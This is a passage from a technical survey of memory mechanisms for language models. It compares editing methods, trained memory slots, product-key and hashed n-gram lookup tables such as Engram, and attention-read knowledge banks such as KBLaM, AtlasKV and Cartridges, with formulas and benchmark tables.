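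| Fine-tuning with a penalty on forgetting | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| GRACE | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

ROME works well for one edit, but the model collapses after 1,000. In their survey, Huang and colleagues attribute this kind of collapse to repeated edits to shared weights, which make the weights grow and disrupt the model's general abilities. GRACE and WISE avoid it by keeping the original layer and using it for unrelated text.

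GRACE retains edits best when the wording is unchanged, but it fails on 92% of rephrased questions. Hartvigsen and colleagues reported that their edits carry over to unseen wordings, but the series of corrections in their test included other wordings of the same questions, so GRACE could store several keys for one fact. A larger radius would also cover more wordings but would affect more unrelated text.

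WISE handles rephrased questions much better than GRACE, but its score on the edited questions drops from 0.98 after one edit to 0.77 after 1,000. Its edits share one matrix and interfere with each other, although answers to unrelated questions are preserved. The comparison comes from WISE's developers, who also chose the settings for GRACE.

### Locas and memory built while reading

Locas trains extra slots while the model reads a long text, so that information remains available after the text has left the attention window. Lu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Locas*, describe two versions. The simpler one, for ordinary two-matrix layers, can write a slot directly from a token. Let $h$ be the hidden state that enters the layer, and $g$ the direction in which a small change to the layer's output would most increase the probability of the token that actually came next. The new slot is

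$$k'=\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert},\qquad v'=\epsilon\,\hat g$$

where $\hat g$ is $g$ after rescaling across all layers and $\epsilon$ sets the strength. When a similar hidden state occurs again, the slot matches and pushes the prediction towards the same token.

Lu and colleagues use a second version for gated layers, which most current models have. They copy the keys of the existing slots that are most active on the current text and set the new values to zero, so the memory has no effect at first. Gradient descent on the text then trains the values. Locas has no switch. Its slots respond to the same patterns as the slots they were copied from, and limits on the length of each vector and the scale of the total output prevent the memory from overwhelming the original layer.

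The table gives the perplexity (lower is better) of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on whole books, at a length of 200,000 tokens. TempLoRA trains a temporary LoRA adapter in the same way. TempLoRA and Locas both let the model attend to only 2,000 tokens at a time.

| Method | Perplexity | New parameters | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the last 2,000 tokens | 20.50 | none | 1 |
| Attention to 16,000 tokens | 18.58 | none | 18.6 |
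| TempLoRA | 19.13 | 73.4 million | 4.7 |
| Locas | 19.04 | 11.0 million | 1.8 |

Locas slightly beats TempLoRA with 15% of the parameters and in well under half the time, though reading more of the text directly still works better. The copied keys matter a great deal, since random keys gave a perplexity of 19.90. Choosing the most active slots to copy makes little difference, as copies of randomly chosen slots reached 19.06 and copies of the least active ones 19.08.

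After the model had absorbed a whole book, its score on the MMLU exam fell from 60.4% to 60.2% with Locas and to 59.8% with TempLoRA. With eight times as many slots, Locas scored 60.3%, while TempLoRA at the corresponding rank fell to 59.2%. The differences are small, but they suggest that a parallel memory can grow without further reducing the model's general performance.

Lower perplexity doesn't necessarily mean that the memory holds facts from the book. With the instruction-tuned version of the same model, Locas cut perplexity from 31.49 to 21.65, while attention to 16,000 tokens of earlier text lowered it only to 31.03. If the earlier text helps so little, most of Locas's improvement must come from something else, probably adaptation to the style of book prose.

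A test on long conversations measures more directly how well the model stores facts. The model processes a dialogue of tens of thousands of tokens and then answers questions about names, dates and preferences. The table gives F1 scores for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| What the model can use | Questions about one fact | Questions that combine facts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither dialogue nor memory | 5.6 | 4.6 |
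| Locas memory only | 6.8 | 8.4 |
| Dialogue only | 37.3 | 23.8 |
| Dialogue and Locas memory | 41.6 | 25.2 |

The memory improves the answers when the dialogue is in the prompt, but recovers almost none of the single facts when it isn't. A larger model with 4 billion parameters did only a little better. Its score on these questions rose from 3.8 to 8.2, compared with 41.2 when it had the dialogue. Next-word training on one pass through a conversation gives the slots few chances to learn a name or a date, and does not train them to retrieve it in answer to a question. CaliNet trained its slots on many repetitions and several wordings of each fact, and they could reproduce most of the facts.

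## Large trained lookup tables

CaliNet's 256 slots and the Neural Knowledge Bank's 3,072 are few enough for the model to compare every key with every hidden state. With a million slots, that becomes too slow. If each key has 1,024 numbers, one token needs about a billion multiplications in a single layer, roughly as many as a complete billion-parameter model uses per token. Most of that work is wasted, since only the few dozen best matches have much effect on the output. A large table therefore needs a faster way to find the right slots. Some designs give the keys a structure that speeds up the search, and others skip the search and compute the slot's address from the input words.

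Most of these tables are trained with the model from the start rather than added to a pretrained one. They still show how a model uses a large separate store, and some can be updated later while the rest of the model stays frozen.

### Product keys

In *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019) build each key from two halves. One list has 1,000 half-keys $a_i$ and another has 1,000 half-keys $b_j$. Every pair $(i,j)$ is a slot with its own value, which gives 1,000,000 slots. The model computes a query from the hidden state and splits it into halves $q_1$ and $q_2$. The match with a slot is then a sum of two numbers:

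$$q\cdot k_{ij}=q_1\cdot a_i+q_2\cdot b_j$$

To find the $k$ best slots, the layer takes four steps.

1. It compares $q_1$ with the first list and keeps the $k$ best half-keys.
2. It compares $q_2$ with the second list and keeps the $k$ best there.
3. It adds the scores for all $k^2$ pairs of these half-keys and keeps the $k$ best pairs.
4. It turns the $k$ scores into weights with a softmax and outputs the weighted sum of the corresponding values.

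Suppose that $k=2$, that the best scores in the first list are 5 and 3, and that the best in the second are 4 and 3.5. The four pairs score 9, 8.5, 7 and 6.5. The layer keeps the first two and weights their values by 0.62 and 0.38.

This search never misses a better slot, because for any half-key outside the top $k$ of its list, at least $k$ others in that list score as high or higher when paired with the same half-key from the other list. Comparing 2,000 half-keys takes as much computation as comparing 1,000 whole keys, which is a thousandth of the full search. With $k=32$, the third step computes only 1,024 more sums.

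The drawback is that a million keys depend on only 2,000 half-keys, so moving one half-key shifts 1,000 keys. The values are independent, however, and they hold nearly all the parameters. With values of length 1,024, the table has about a billion parameters, of which the layer reads about 33,000 per search. In Lample and colleagues' tests, a 12-layer transformer with such a memory outperformed a 24-layer transformer without one and was about twice as fast.

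### Memory layers on factual questions

*Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024) replaces the feed-forward network in some transformer layers with a product-key memory. The memory layers share one table of slots, so adding a memory layer does not require a new table. Berges and colleagues trained models on up to a trillion tokens, with up to 128 billion parameters in the memory and up to 8 billion in the rest of the model.

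The models with memory did better than ordinary models trained with more than twice the computation, and the gains were largest on factual questions. With 64 million slots, a 1.3-billion-parameter model approached the factual accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model that took about ten times as much computation to train. Even with 64 million slots, each half-key list has only about 8,000 entries.

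To test whether a table of 128 billion parameters helps only because of its size, Berges and colleagues also compared memory layers with mixture-of-experts models, which store many feed-forward networks and run only a few per token. The memory layers still did better when computation and total parameters were the same. For recalling facts, dividing the parameters into millions of small slots therefore seems more efficient than dividing them into fewer, larger networks.

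### Choosing which slots to update

A model that reads only a few slots per token can learn new facts with little damage to old ones. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) freezes everything except a small set of slot values, which it reselects for each batch of training text.

The slots that the new text uses most are not always the best ones to change, because some of them serve almost all text. Lin and colleagues rank slots with a formula borrowed from document search. Let $c(i)$ be the number of times the new batch reads slot $i$, and let $B$ be a set of background batches from ordinary pretraining text, of which $n_i$ read the slot at least once. The score is

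$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\;\log\frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 background batches. One slot accounts for 4% of the new batch's reads, but 990 background batches also use it, so its score is $0.04\times\ln(1001/991)\approx 0.0004$. A second slot accounts for only 1% of the reads, but just four background batches use it. Its score is $0.01\times\ln(1001/5)\approx 0.053$, more than a hundred times higher. Training updates only the highest-scoring slots.

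After training on new facts, the model's F1 on Natural Questions fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory finetuning, although it learned the new facts about equally well with all three methods. LoRA probably causes more forgetting than sparse memory finetuning because it changes the computation for every token, whereas a changed memory slot affects the output only when the model looks it up. Sparse memory finetuning requires a model that already has a memory layer, so it can't be applied directly to an ordinary pretrained model.

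### Feed-forward layers that receive only the current token

A model that uses product keys must compute a hidden state before it can select a slot. If the table is indexed by the input words instead, the program can determine which rows to fetch as soon as it has the text.

The simplest address is the current token. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, train transformers with up to 1 billion parameters in which every feed-forward layer receives the token's original embedding $x_0$ instead of its hidden state $h_l$:

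$$h_{l+1}=h_l+\text{Attn}(h_l)+\text{FFN}_l(x_0)$$

Each layer has one possible output per token in the vocabulary, or about 128,000 in total. A program can compute them all once, store them and replace the layer with a lookup. This saves computation but needs more storage. The largest model has 24 layers, and if its hidden states have length 2,048, the full table has about 6.3 billion numbers, several times as many as the model has parameters. The program can keep the rows for common tokens in fast memory and the rest on a disk.

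The design also makes the slots easier to study, because their possible inputs are a fixed list of tokens instead of endlessly varied hidden states. Jaiswal and colleagues grouped tokens by the slots they activate and found clusters of personal names, places and punctuation marks. When they reduced the contribution of the feed-forward layers, performance fell more on tasks that depend on recall than on tasks that depend on reasoning. This is consistent with the view that feed-forward layers act as memories, although this model was designed to make them do so.

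Many facts are hard to look up by a single token. The table returns the same vector for "Jordan" whether the text is about the country or the basketball player, and it has no row for "Space Needle". Attention alone has to combine words. This design performs worse than an ordinary transformer, so Jaiswal and colleagues propose a compromise, Flex-MemoryLLM, in which part of each feed-forward layer again receives the hidden state.

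### How Engram finds and uses a row

Engram, from DeepSeek and Peking University, is a module placed before attention in a few layers (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*). It uses the last two and the last three tokens as addresses. For example, at "Ireland" in the prompt "The capital of Ireland is", the addresses are "of Ireland" and "capital of Ireland".

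Engram first maps each token to a standard form, for instance by lower-casing it, so that different spellings of a word share an address. A tokenizer often has separate tokens for "Apple" and for "apple" with a space in front. This mapping reduces a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%, to about 99,000.

That still leaves almost 10 billion possible pairs and far more triples, too many for each to have its own row. Engram uses a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns the token numbers into a row number. As *Paper Summary #17* (2026) explains, the function has to take word order into account. XOR, which compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ, gives the same result in either order. If "New" is token 5 and "York" is token 3, both orders give 6. Engram therefore multiplies each token number by a constant that depends on its position before applying XOR.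 With constants 3 and 7, "New York" gives $15\oplus 21=26$ and "York New" gives $9\oplus 35=42$. In a table with 11 rows, the remainders after division by 11 send them to rows 4 and 9.

Unrelated phrases will still share rows. According to *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the tables of the 27-billion-parameter model have about 2.26 million rows, so on average about 4,300 possible word pairs share each row. Most of those pairs never occur in real text, but many do. Engram therefore uses eight hash functions ("heads") for pairs and eight for triples, each with its own table. Two phrases that share a row in one table will almost certainly have different rows in the others. Joining the 16 rows end to end gives the vector $e_t$, which has 1,280 numbers in this model.

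Up to this point the result depends only on the wording. To take account of the context, Engram computes a key and a value from $e_t$ and compares the key with the current hidden state $h_t$:

$$k_t=W_Ke_t,\qquad v_t=W_Ve_t,\qquad \alpha_t=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{norm}(h_t)\cdot\text{norm}(k_t)}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and "norm" rescales a vector to a standard length of about $\sqrt d$. The gate $\alpha_t$ multiplies the value. Because of the rescaling, the number inside $\sigma$ is $\sqrt d$ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, leaving aside any learned scaling. With $d=2{,}560$, a cosine of 0.1 gives a gate of 0.99 and a cosine of −0.1 gives 0.01. A cosine of zero gives 0.5, so the model has to learn to produce a negative cosine to block an unwanted row.

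Finally, a small filter mixes in the gated values of a few earlier tokens, and the model adds the result to the hidden state. The models in the study keep four parallel versions of the hidden state. All four use the same table and value, but each has its own gate.

Gates opened widely at the end of fixed phrases, including names such as "the Milky Way" and "Alexander the Great" and the figure of speech "By the way". The table treats both kinds of phrase alike and stores any useful information about a frequent sequence of words, not only facts.

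### Dividing parameters between experts and the table

Lookup tables and extra experts both add parameters without adding much computation. Cheng and colleagues compared them by fixing the total number of parameters and the number used for each token, then varying how the remaining parameters were split between experts and the table. They trained models with about 5.7 billion and 9.9 billion parameters at a range of splits.

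Loss on held-out text was lowest when the table received 20% to 25% of the idle parameters. In the larger model, it fell from 1.7248 with experts only to 1.7109 with about 20% in the table. With about 60% in the table, the model was still as good as one with experts only. Beyond that point, the model loses too much of the computation that depends on context.

They then trained larger models on 262 billion tokens each. Engram-27B has 55 selectable experts instead of 72 and uses the freed parameters for lookup tables with 5.7 billion parameters, at layers 2 and 15. Engram-40B enlarges the lookup tables to 18.5 billion parameters. All three models in the results table activate 3.8 billion parameters per token.

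| Test | Experts only, 27B | Engram-27B | Engram-40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (facts, many about little-known subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MMLU (broad exam) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| MATH | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

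(The abstract gives the MMLU gain as 3.4 points, but these scores differ by 3.0.)

Surprisingly for a table meant to hold knowledge, the gains are smallest on the two tests that most directly measure recall and largest on reasoning. PopQA scores rose by 0.2 points with the smaller table and by 2.0 with the larger one. One possible reason for the small recall gains is that training updates a row only when a phrase that uses it appears, so the rows for rare names receive little training.

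### What the table takes over

Cheng and colleagues attribute the gains in reasoning to the table doing some of the lower layers' work. In an earlier experiment they cite, a model needed six layers to recognise "Diana, Princess of Wales". Its hidden state at "Wales" represented first the country, then a title, then the person. A lookup can supply some of this information at once, leaving more layers for other work.

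Two measurements support the explanation. The researchers compared Engram with a model without a table by applying the output matrix to each layer's hidden state, as Geva's group did. The predictions from Engram's early layers were closer to its final prediction than those from the other model's early layers were to its own. The researchers also compared the two models' hidden states at the ends of names, and found that those from layer 5 of Engram-27B were most similar to those from around layer 12 of the other model, although this similarity doesn't prove that the layers do the same job.

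In a 12-layer model, a single table worked best at layer 2, where it cut the loss from 1.808 to 1.770. Later layers gave smaller gains, presumably because the lower layers had already computed what the table would supply. Layer 1 was also worse than layer 2, because the gate depends on context from attention and no attention had run yet. Splitting the table between layers 2 and 6 lowered the loss slightly further, to 1.768.

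Attention appears to benefit as well, because it no longer has to join neighbouring words. The researchers gave Engram and the model without a table extra training on long texts, then tested whether each could find several items planted in a long text. An earlier Engram checkpoint scored 97.0 and the other model 84.2, even though the checkpoint's pretraining loss was no better.

To find out which abilities depend on the table, Cheng and colleagues set its output to zero in a trained model. On factual tests, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its score, with the lowest figure on TriviaQA. On reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text, it kept 81% to 93%. They conclude that the table is the model's primary store of factual knowledge.

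That conclusion is too strong. The experts-only model had no table and scored within two points of Engram-27B on TriviaQA, so the table mostly holds facts that the model would otherwise have stored in its experts. Switching the table off also creates hidden states that the remaining layers never encountered in training, as the researchers warn. In *Qwen4's 35B is really about 55B*, Kellogg (2026) calculated the losses for the other tests from the researchers' figure. The MATH score fell by 64%, within the 56% to 71% range for factual recall, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell by 38%. Either the table holds a good deal of mathematical procedure, or switching it off also impairs abilities stored elsewhere. A better test would be to swap the rows of two names and check whether the answers change accordingly, much as Verga and colleagues did when they altered stored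 triples.

### Keeping the table outside the GPU

Since the text alone determines which rows are needed, a computer can fetch them from host memory while the GPU is still working on the first layer. A mixture-of-experts model can't fetch its experts this early, because its choice of experts depends on hidden states. Cheng and colleagues attached a 100-billion-parameter table to models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters and kept the whole table in host memory. Output speed fell by 1.9% and 2.8%, respectively.

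Ma and colleagues measured larger slowdowns with two Engram modules and different hardware, 8% for Qwen3-4B and 7% for Qwen3-8B. Moving the table to a memory unit shared by several servers added at most about one percentage point. They found that the amount of data, 5 kilobytes per token and layer, is not a problem, but that it has to arrive quickly. In their example with Qwen3-32B, the rows for a table at layer 2 have to arrive within the roughly 56 microseconds that the first layer takes.

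### Filling the table from another model

Engram learns its rows from scratch, so very large tables take a lot of compute to train. In *Memory Grafting*, Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2026) fill most of the table in advance with hidden states from a stronger model. They take the million most frequent sequences of each length from two to four tokens, run them through a model such as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and store the hidden state of each sequence's last token. At each position, the new model looks up the longest stored sequence that ends there. If there is none, it uses an ordinary Engram table. The stored vectors stay frozen, and training adjusts only the projections and gates that connect them to the new model.

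Memory Grafting takes its frozen table from a finished model and uses it in a model that is still in pretraining, so it does not add knowledge to an already pretrained model.

| Average over nine tests | Experts only | Engram | Memory Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 billion trained parameters | 51.95 | 52.43 | 53.86 |
| 0.92 billion trained parameters | 45.62 | 45.03 | 46.98 |

Memory Grafting scored best on all nine tests at the larger size. Engram's low average at the smaller size comes entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, on which it scored 47%. Without BoolQ, Engram averages 44.8 and the model with only experts averages 44.3.

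The columns match in trained parameters but not in total storage. With Qwen3.5 as the source, the frozen vectors take about 12 gigabytes for each of two layers. Together they hold about 12 billion numbers, over four times the larger model's trained parameters. The tests also mostly cover common sense, reading, and predicting the last word of a passage, so they give little indication of how many facts the new model gained from the old one.

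### A table for a finished model

*When to Adapt* (Hou and Wang, 2026) does attach such a table to a finished model. Its Engram Adapter adds 12 small tables of 90,007 rows each to a frozen Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B and uses them at four layers. Training updates only the tables, projections and gates, which total about 154 million parameters for Qwen3-4B, somewhat more than a rank-64 LoRA.

The adapter is meant to act only on text from its own field. During training, the program marks every row it looks up for the training text. Later, a sequence of tokens contributes only if all four of its hash functions lead to marked rows. If 30% of the rows were marked and the hashes were independent, an unknown phrase would pass this test less than 1% of the time.

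In practice, the filter lets through many more tokens. Hou and Wang trained one adapter on news and another on medical questions, then tested each on the other's field. Between 26% and 28% of the tokens still activated at least one group of tables. Different fields share many ordinary phrases, and the hash functions are not independent, because they all use the same token numbers. The learned gate and the projection then reduced the effect, so the added vector's length averaged only 0.08% of the hidden state's.

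The news adapter's small additions still changed 7.55% of the model's answers to medical questions, but the improvements and errors nearly cancelled out, and accuracy went from 53.65% to 53.60%. Across the tests outside the training field, the adapters kept between 99.4% and 100.1% of the original model's average score, while comparable adapters that are always active lost a lot of accuracy on legal questions.

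The adapters also improved accuracy on the two tasks they were trained for, sorting news stories by topic and answering medical exam questions, but these are weak tests of added knowledge. For the medical exam, the Qwen3-4B version used only 1,000 training questions, too few to cover much of the medicine it tests. The study gives good evidence that a word-based table can limit side effects, but little evidence about how many new facts it can store.

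### Released models with lookup tables

Several models released in 2026 use their input to look up entries in tables. Google's Gemma 4 has a second embedding table for every layer (Botmonster Tech, *Gemma 4 architecture explained*, 2026). This design is similar to the token-only memory of Jaiswal and colleagues, but Gemma keeps its ordinary feed-forward layers.

Other models have tables for short sequences of tokens. According to *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026), 31.4 billion of LongCat-Flash-Lite's 68.5 billion parameters are in such a table. Its developers also trained a version that uses the same number of parameters for additional experts, and they concluded that the version with the table performs better. Guyot (2026) reports in *Qwen4-Max* that the table in Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, from November 2026, adds 328 billion parameters.

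The clearest case is Qwen4-35B-A3B, which Qwen released in early December 2026 under a licence that lets anyone download and modify it. The parameter count in its name excludes a table of 20.5 billion parameters. According to Kellogg, the design follows Engram closely. For each token, the model looks up eight rows based on the last two tokens and eight based on the last three, and layer 2 adds the result through four gates. Each row has 128 numbers, so the table has about 160 million rows. DeepSeek itself seems to have been slower to adopt the idea. Engram is not among the three main upgrades listed in the abstract for its V4 models.

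The released models LongCat-Flash-Lite and Qwen4-35B-A3B devote 46% and 37% of their parameters to the table, compared with 21% in Engram-27B. A larger share is reasonable if the table can stay in cheap storage, because how best to split a fixed number of parameters is then no longer the main concern. Unsloth's guide to running the Qwen model, *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, notes that the table comes as a separate file and that a program can read single rows from a solid-state drive. In one user's tests, reported in InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here* (2026), the model produced about 127 tokens per second on a consumer graphics card with the table stored off the card.

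Keeping the table in a separate file might also make it possible to update a model by retraining or replacing only the table. Kellogg describes two studies of this from October 2026. One trained the table on several wordings of each new fact and limited changes to rows that many phrases share. The other found that updating only the table preserved more of the model's skill in mathematics and programming than LoRA did, but the model learned less of the new material.

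Sparse memory finetuning had matched LoRA on new facts, and the difference may come from how the two kinds of table are addressed. A memory layer selects slots using the hidden state, so two wordings of a question can lead to the same slot if the model represents them similarly. In a table addressed by words, "capital of Ireland" and "Ireland's capital" have different rows, so a fact written into one is missing from the other unless the training text includes both wordings.

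## Banks of keys and values read by attention

Attention, unlike a table indexed by words, can match two wordings of a question to the same entry if they produce similar query vectors. The attention formula is the same wherever its keys and values come from, so a program can append key-value pairs made from a database or a document to those of the prompt.

If a trained encoder makes the key-value pairs, adding a fact takes one pass through the encoder, and deleting a fact means removing one pair. CaliNet's feed-forward slots, in contrast, have to be retrained whenever the facts change. But the bank's entries compete with the prompt for attention weight in the softmax, so a large bank can take most of the weight even if no entry is relevant.

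### How a bank and a prompt share attention

Suppose a query has scores $s_i$ with the prompt's tokens and $t_m$ with the bank's entries. The sum of the exponentials in each group is that group's attention mass:

$$Z_P=\sum_i e^{s_i},\qquad Z_B=\sum_m e^{t_m}$$

If attention would output $o_P$ with the prompt alone and $o_B$ with the bank alone, its output with both is

$$\frac{Z_P}{Z_P+Z_B}\,o_P+\frac{Z_B}{Z_P+Z_B}\,o_B$$

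In the earlier example, the query of "is" scored 0, 2, 0, 3 and 1 against "The capital of Ireland is", which gives the prompt a mass of 32.2. A bank entry with a score of 0 has a mass of 1. The prompt keeps 24% of the attention weight with 100 such entries and 0.3% with 10,000.

### KBLaM: one pair for each triple

*KBLaM* (Wang, Isazawa and colleagues, 2024) turns each triple into one key and one value for a frozen Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. For (Ireland, capital, Dublin), an existing sentence encoder converts "The capital of Ireland" into one vector and "Dublin" into another, each with 1,536 numbers. Trained matrices then project the first vector to a key $\tilde k_m$ and the second to a value $\tilde v_m$ for each layer. *Facts as Experts* divided triples between keys and values in the same way.

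With $M$ triples in the bank, the attention output for the $n$-th token of the prompt is

$$y_n=\frac{\sum_{m=1}^{M}e^{\tilde q_n\cdot\tilde k_m/\sqrt d}\;\tilde v_m+\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{q_n\cdot k_i/\sqrt d}\;v_i}{\sum_{m=1}^{M}e^{\tilde q_n\cdot\tilde k_m/\sqrt d}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{q_n\cdot k_i/\sqrt d}}$$

The query for the bank, $\tilde q_n$, comes from an extra query matrix that starts as a copy of the model's own and changes during training. The later system *SR-KI* (2025) keeps this design, including the shared softmax.

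Bank entries have no queries, so they don't attend to each other or to the prompt. Their order makes no difference, and changing one entry doesn't affect the others. In an ordinary KV cache, changing one word alters the keys and values of every token after it.

The number of comparisons grows linearly with the size of the bank. With a bank of 10,000 triples, a 20-token question needs about 200,000 comparisons per head. If the same triples were written into the prompt as text, at 20 tokens each, they would take up about 200,000 tokens, and reading them would take about 20 billion comparisons. If the system reads the text once and keeps its KV cache, each new question needs only about 4 million. That is still 20 times as many as with the bank, because the bank stores each triple as a single entry.

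To keep a growing bank from taking too much attention weight from the prompt, Wang and colleagues add $\log C-\log M$ to every score in a bank of $M$ entries when the model runs. They set $C$ to 100, the largest number of triples per bank in training. In the example, 10,000 entries with a score of 0 then have a total unnormalized weight of 100, and the prompt again gets 24% of the attention. But the correction also lowers the weight of the right entry. If the other entries score 0, an entry with a score of 8 gets 96% of the attention in a bank of 100 but only 18% in a bank of 10,000 after the correction. To get back to 96%, its score would have to rise by $\ln 100\approx 4.6$.

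For training, GPT generated about 135,000 invented triples that give a description, a purpose and objectives for made-up names. The facts are unrelated to the names, so "Posh Poodle", for example, is a line of organic teas. Each training example has a bank of 10 to 100 triples and a question about one, several or none of them. Since the name gives no hint of the answer, the model has to read the bank. Training takes one or two days on a single GPU, and the projections then work on other collections.

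### What KBLaM gets right and wrong

KBLaM answered questions about invented triples not in its training data roughly as well as the same model with the triples in its prompt. It could use more than 10,000 triples, while prompting ran out of memory above 200. Attention in a middle layer usually gave the right triple the most weight. Wang and colleagues compared this with BM25, a standard search formula that matches words. BM25 was slightly better at ranking the right triple first when the question used the exact name, but KBLaM was better when GPT-4 had reworded the name, for example from "Euler's Edifice" to "Euler's Building".

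KBLaM also learned to refuse questions whose answers were not in the bank. In a test with 80 answerable and 20 unanswerable questions, it continued to recognise the unanswerable ones as the bank grew, but it also refused more and more of the answerable ones. The text version had the same problem, which worsened faster. Putting the bank in every third layer instead of every layer made little difference to the answers but led to more wrong refusals. With the bank in every tenth layer, the model never refused.

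KBLaM did worse on triples taken from the emails of the energy company Enron than on invented ones, but still did better than the model without a bank. Wang and colleagues blame the narrow training data. They also warn that a single vector may not preserve exact names or numbers. This is a serious limitation because many of the facts people want to add, such as capitals and dates, are names or numbers. Their tests used only descriptions, purposes and objectives, where an approximate answer can still be right.

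Documents also have to be converted into triples first, so the bank lacks any fact that the conversion misses. Microsoft's *Introducing KBLaM* describes a pipeline in which small language models extract structured data and a clustering program then processes it.

### AtlasKV: searching a billion triples

In *AtlasKV*, Huang, Tsang and colleagues (2025) address both the narrow training data and the computing resources a large bank requires. They train on 20,000 of the about 1.5 billion triples in a knowledge graph. They remove the subject or object of each triple and use it as the value. A language model then turns the relation into a noun, which is combined with the remaining part of the triple to form the key. For example, a triple with the relation "because" can give the key "the cause of John founded StockLemon.com". The resulting data cover far more kinds of property than KBLaM's three.

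AtlasKV arranges its keys in three levels. It groups similar keys into clusters and gives each cluster a key that pools the keys below it. A billion triples have a million cluster keys above them, and 1,000 keys above those. When the model runs, it searches these levels in three steps at each layer that uses the bank.

1. It compares the query with the 1,000 top keys and keeps the best 128.
2. It compares the query with the roughly 128,000 keys below these and keeps the best 64.
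3. It compares the query with the roughly 64,000 triples below these and passes the best 16 to attention.

This takes about 193,000 comparisons, roughly one for every 5,000 triples. It also limits competition in the softmax, since only 16 entries share the weight with the prompt. Unlike a product-key search, it can miss the best entry, because a matching triple may belong to a cluster whose pooled key matches poorly.

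AtlasKV needs less than 20 gigabytes of GPU memory with a billion triples, while KBLaM needs more than 40 gigabytes with 100,000. However, the rest of AtlasKV's bank has to be stored outside GPU memory. A billion keys and values take about 1.5 terabytes at two bytes per number with the smaller of the two encoders that Huang and colleagues used. Moving keys in and out of the GPU also takes time. With 10,000 triples, a run averaged 6.2 seconds with the search and 2.1 seconds without it.

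The table shows how often the right triple received the most attention in a middle layer after both systems had trained for 3,000 steps. Judging by the percentages, each figure comes from about 55 questions, so one question changes a figure by almost two percentage points.

| Test and bank size | KBLaM | AtlasKV, all keys compared | AtlasKV with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron, 100 triples | 50.9% | 76.4% | 67.3% |
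| Enron, 10,000 | 9.1% | 27.3% | 21.8% |
| ATLAS-CC, 100 | 21.8% | 96.4% | 89.1% |
| ATLAS-CC, 10,000 | 3.6% | 61.8% | 40.0% |
| ATLAS-Pes2o, 100 | 16.4% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| ATLAS-Pes2o, 10,000 | 0.0% | 47.3% | 16.4% |

Accuracy falls steeply as the bank grows, and these results cover at most 10,000 triples, though one further test of the search settings used 100,000. The memory figure for a billion triples shows that a bank of that size fits on a GPU, but there is no evidence that the model finds the right triple in it. The two ATLAS tests also favour AtlasKV, because the same procedure produced both the tests and its training data. Its lead is smaller on Enron, where the questions are about the properties KBLaM was trained on.

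Two controls support the claim that the model reads the bank. In the first, the model had a bank of 100 triples that lacked the answers. GPT-4o graded its responses from 0 to 1, and the averages on the two ATLAS tests were 0.11 and 0.14, compared with 0.46 and 0.51 for a bank of 10,000 triples that included the answers. In the second, Huang and colleagues trained a version on keys paired with random values. Its training loss matched the normal version's at first, but later only the normal version's loss dropped sharply, presumably when it had learned to look facts up.

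AtlasKV's answers can still be inexact. One triple records Morocco's opinion that synthetic biology should count as "a new and emerging issue", but its answer called it "a new frontier". Like KBLaM, AtlasKV treats each triple as an independent fact, so it discards the graph links that might be needed to answer a question.

### Cartridges: a trained cache for a document

*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) trains a small KV cache for a whole document or collection, without using triples. A cartridge has $p$ keys and values per layer, which the model uses as if they were cached from $p$ earlier tokens. The model is frozen while gradient descent trains the keys and values. Software that already manages KV caches needs little modification to load a cartridge.

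Eyuboglu and colleagues train cartridges with a procedure they call self-study. It replaced the more obvious method of having the model predict the document's text word by word. Cartridges trained that way memorised the text perfectly in 107 times less memory than the text's ordinary KV cache, but the model then handled other requests poorly, including questions about the same text.

1. They give the model a chunk of the document and a general instruction, one of several that steer it towards different kinds of question.
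2. The model writes a question about the chunk and answers it.
3. They run the model over this conversation twice. The "teacher" run has the chunk in its prompt, and the "student" run has the cartridge instead.
4. They adjust the cartridge so that the student's next-token probabilities move closer to the teacher's.

If $c$ is the chunk, $x$ the conversation and $Z$ the cartridge, the loss is

$$\mathcal L(Z)=\sum_{(x,c)}\sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid c,x_{<i})\,\big\|\,P_Z(\cdot\mid x_{<i})\big),\qquad D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_w P(w)\ln\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

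If the next word names a patient's medicine, the teacher might give "aspirin" a probability of 0.9 and "ibuprofen" 0.1, while the student gives each 0.5. This position then adds $0.9\ln 1.8+0.1\ln 0.2\approx 0.37$ to the loss. This contribution falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The cartridge learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, not just from the word that appears in the conversation.

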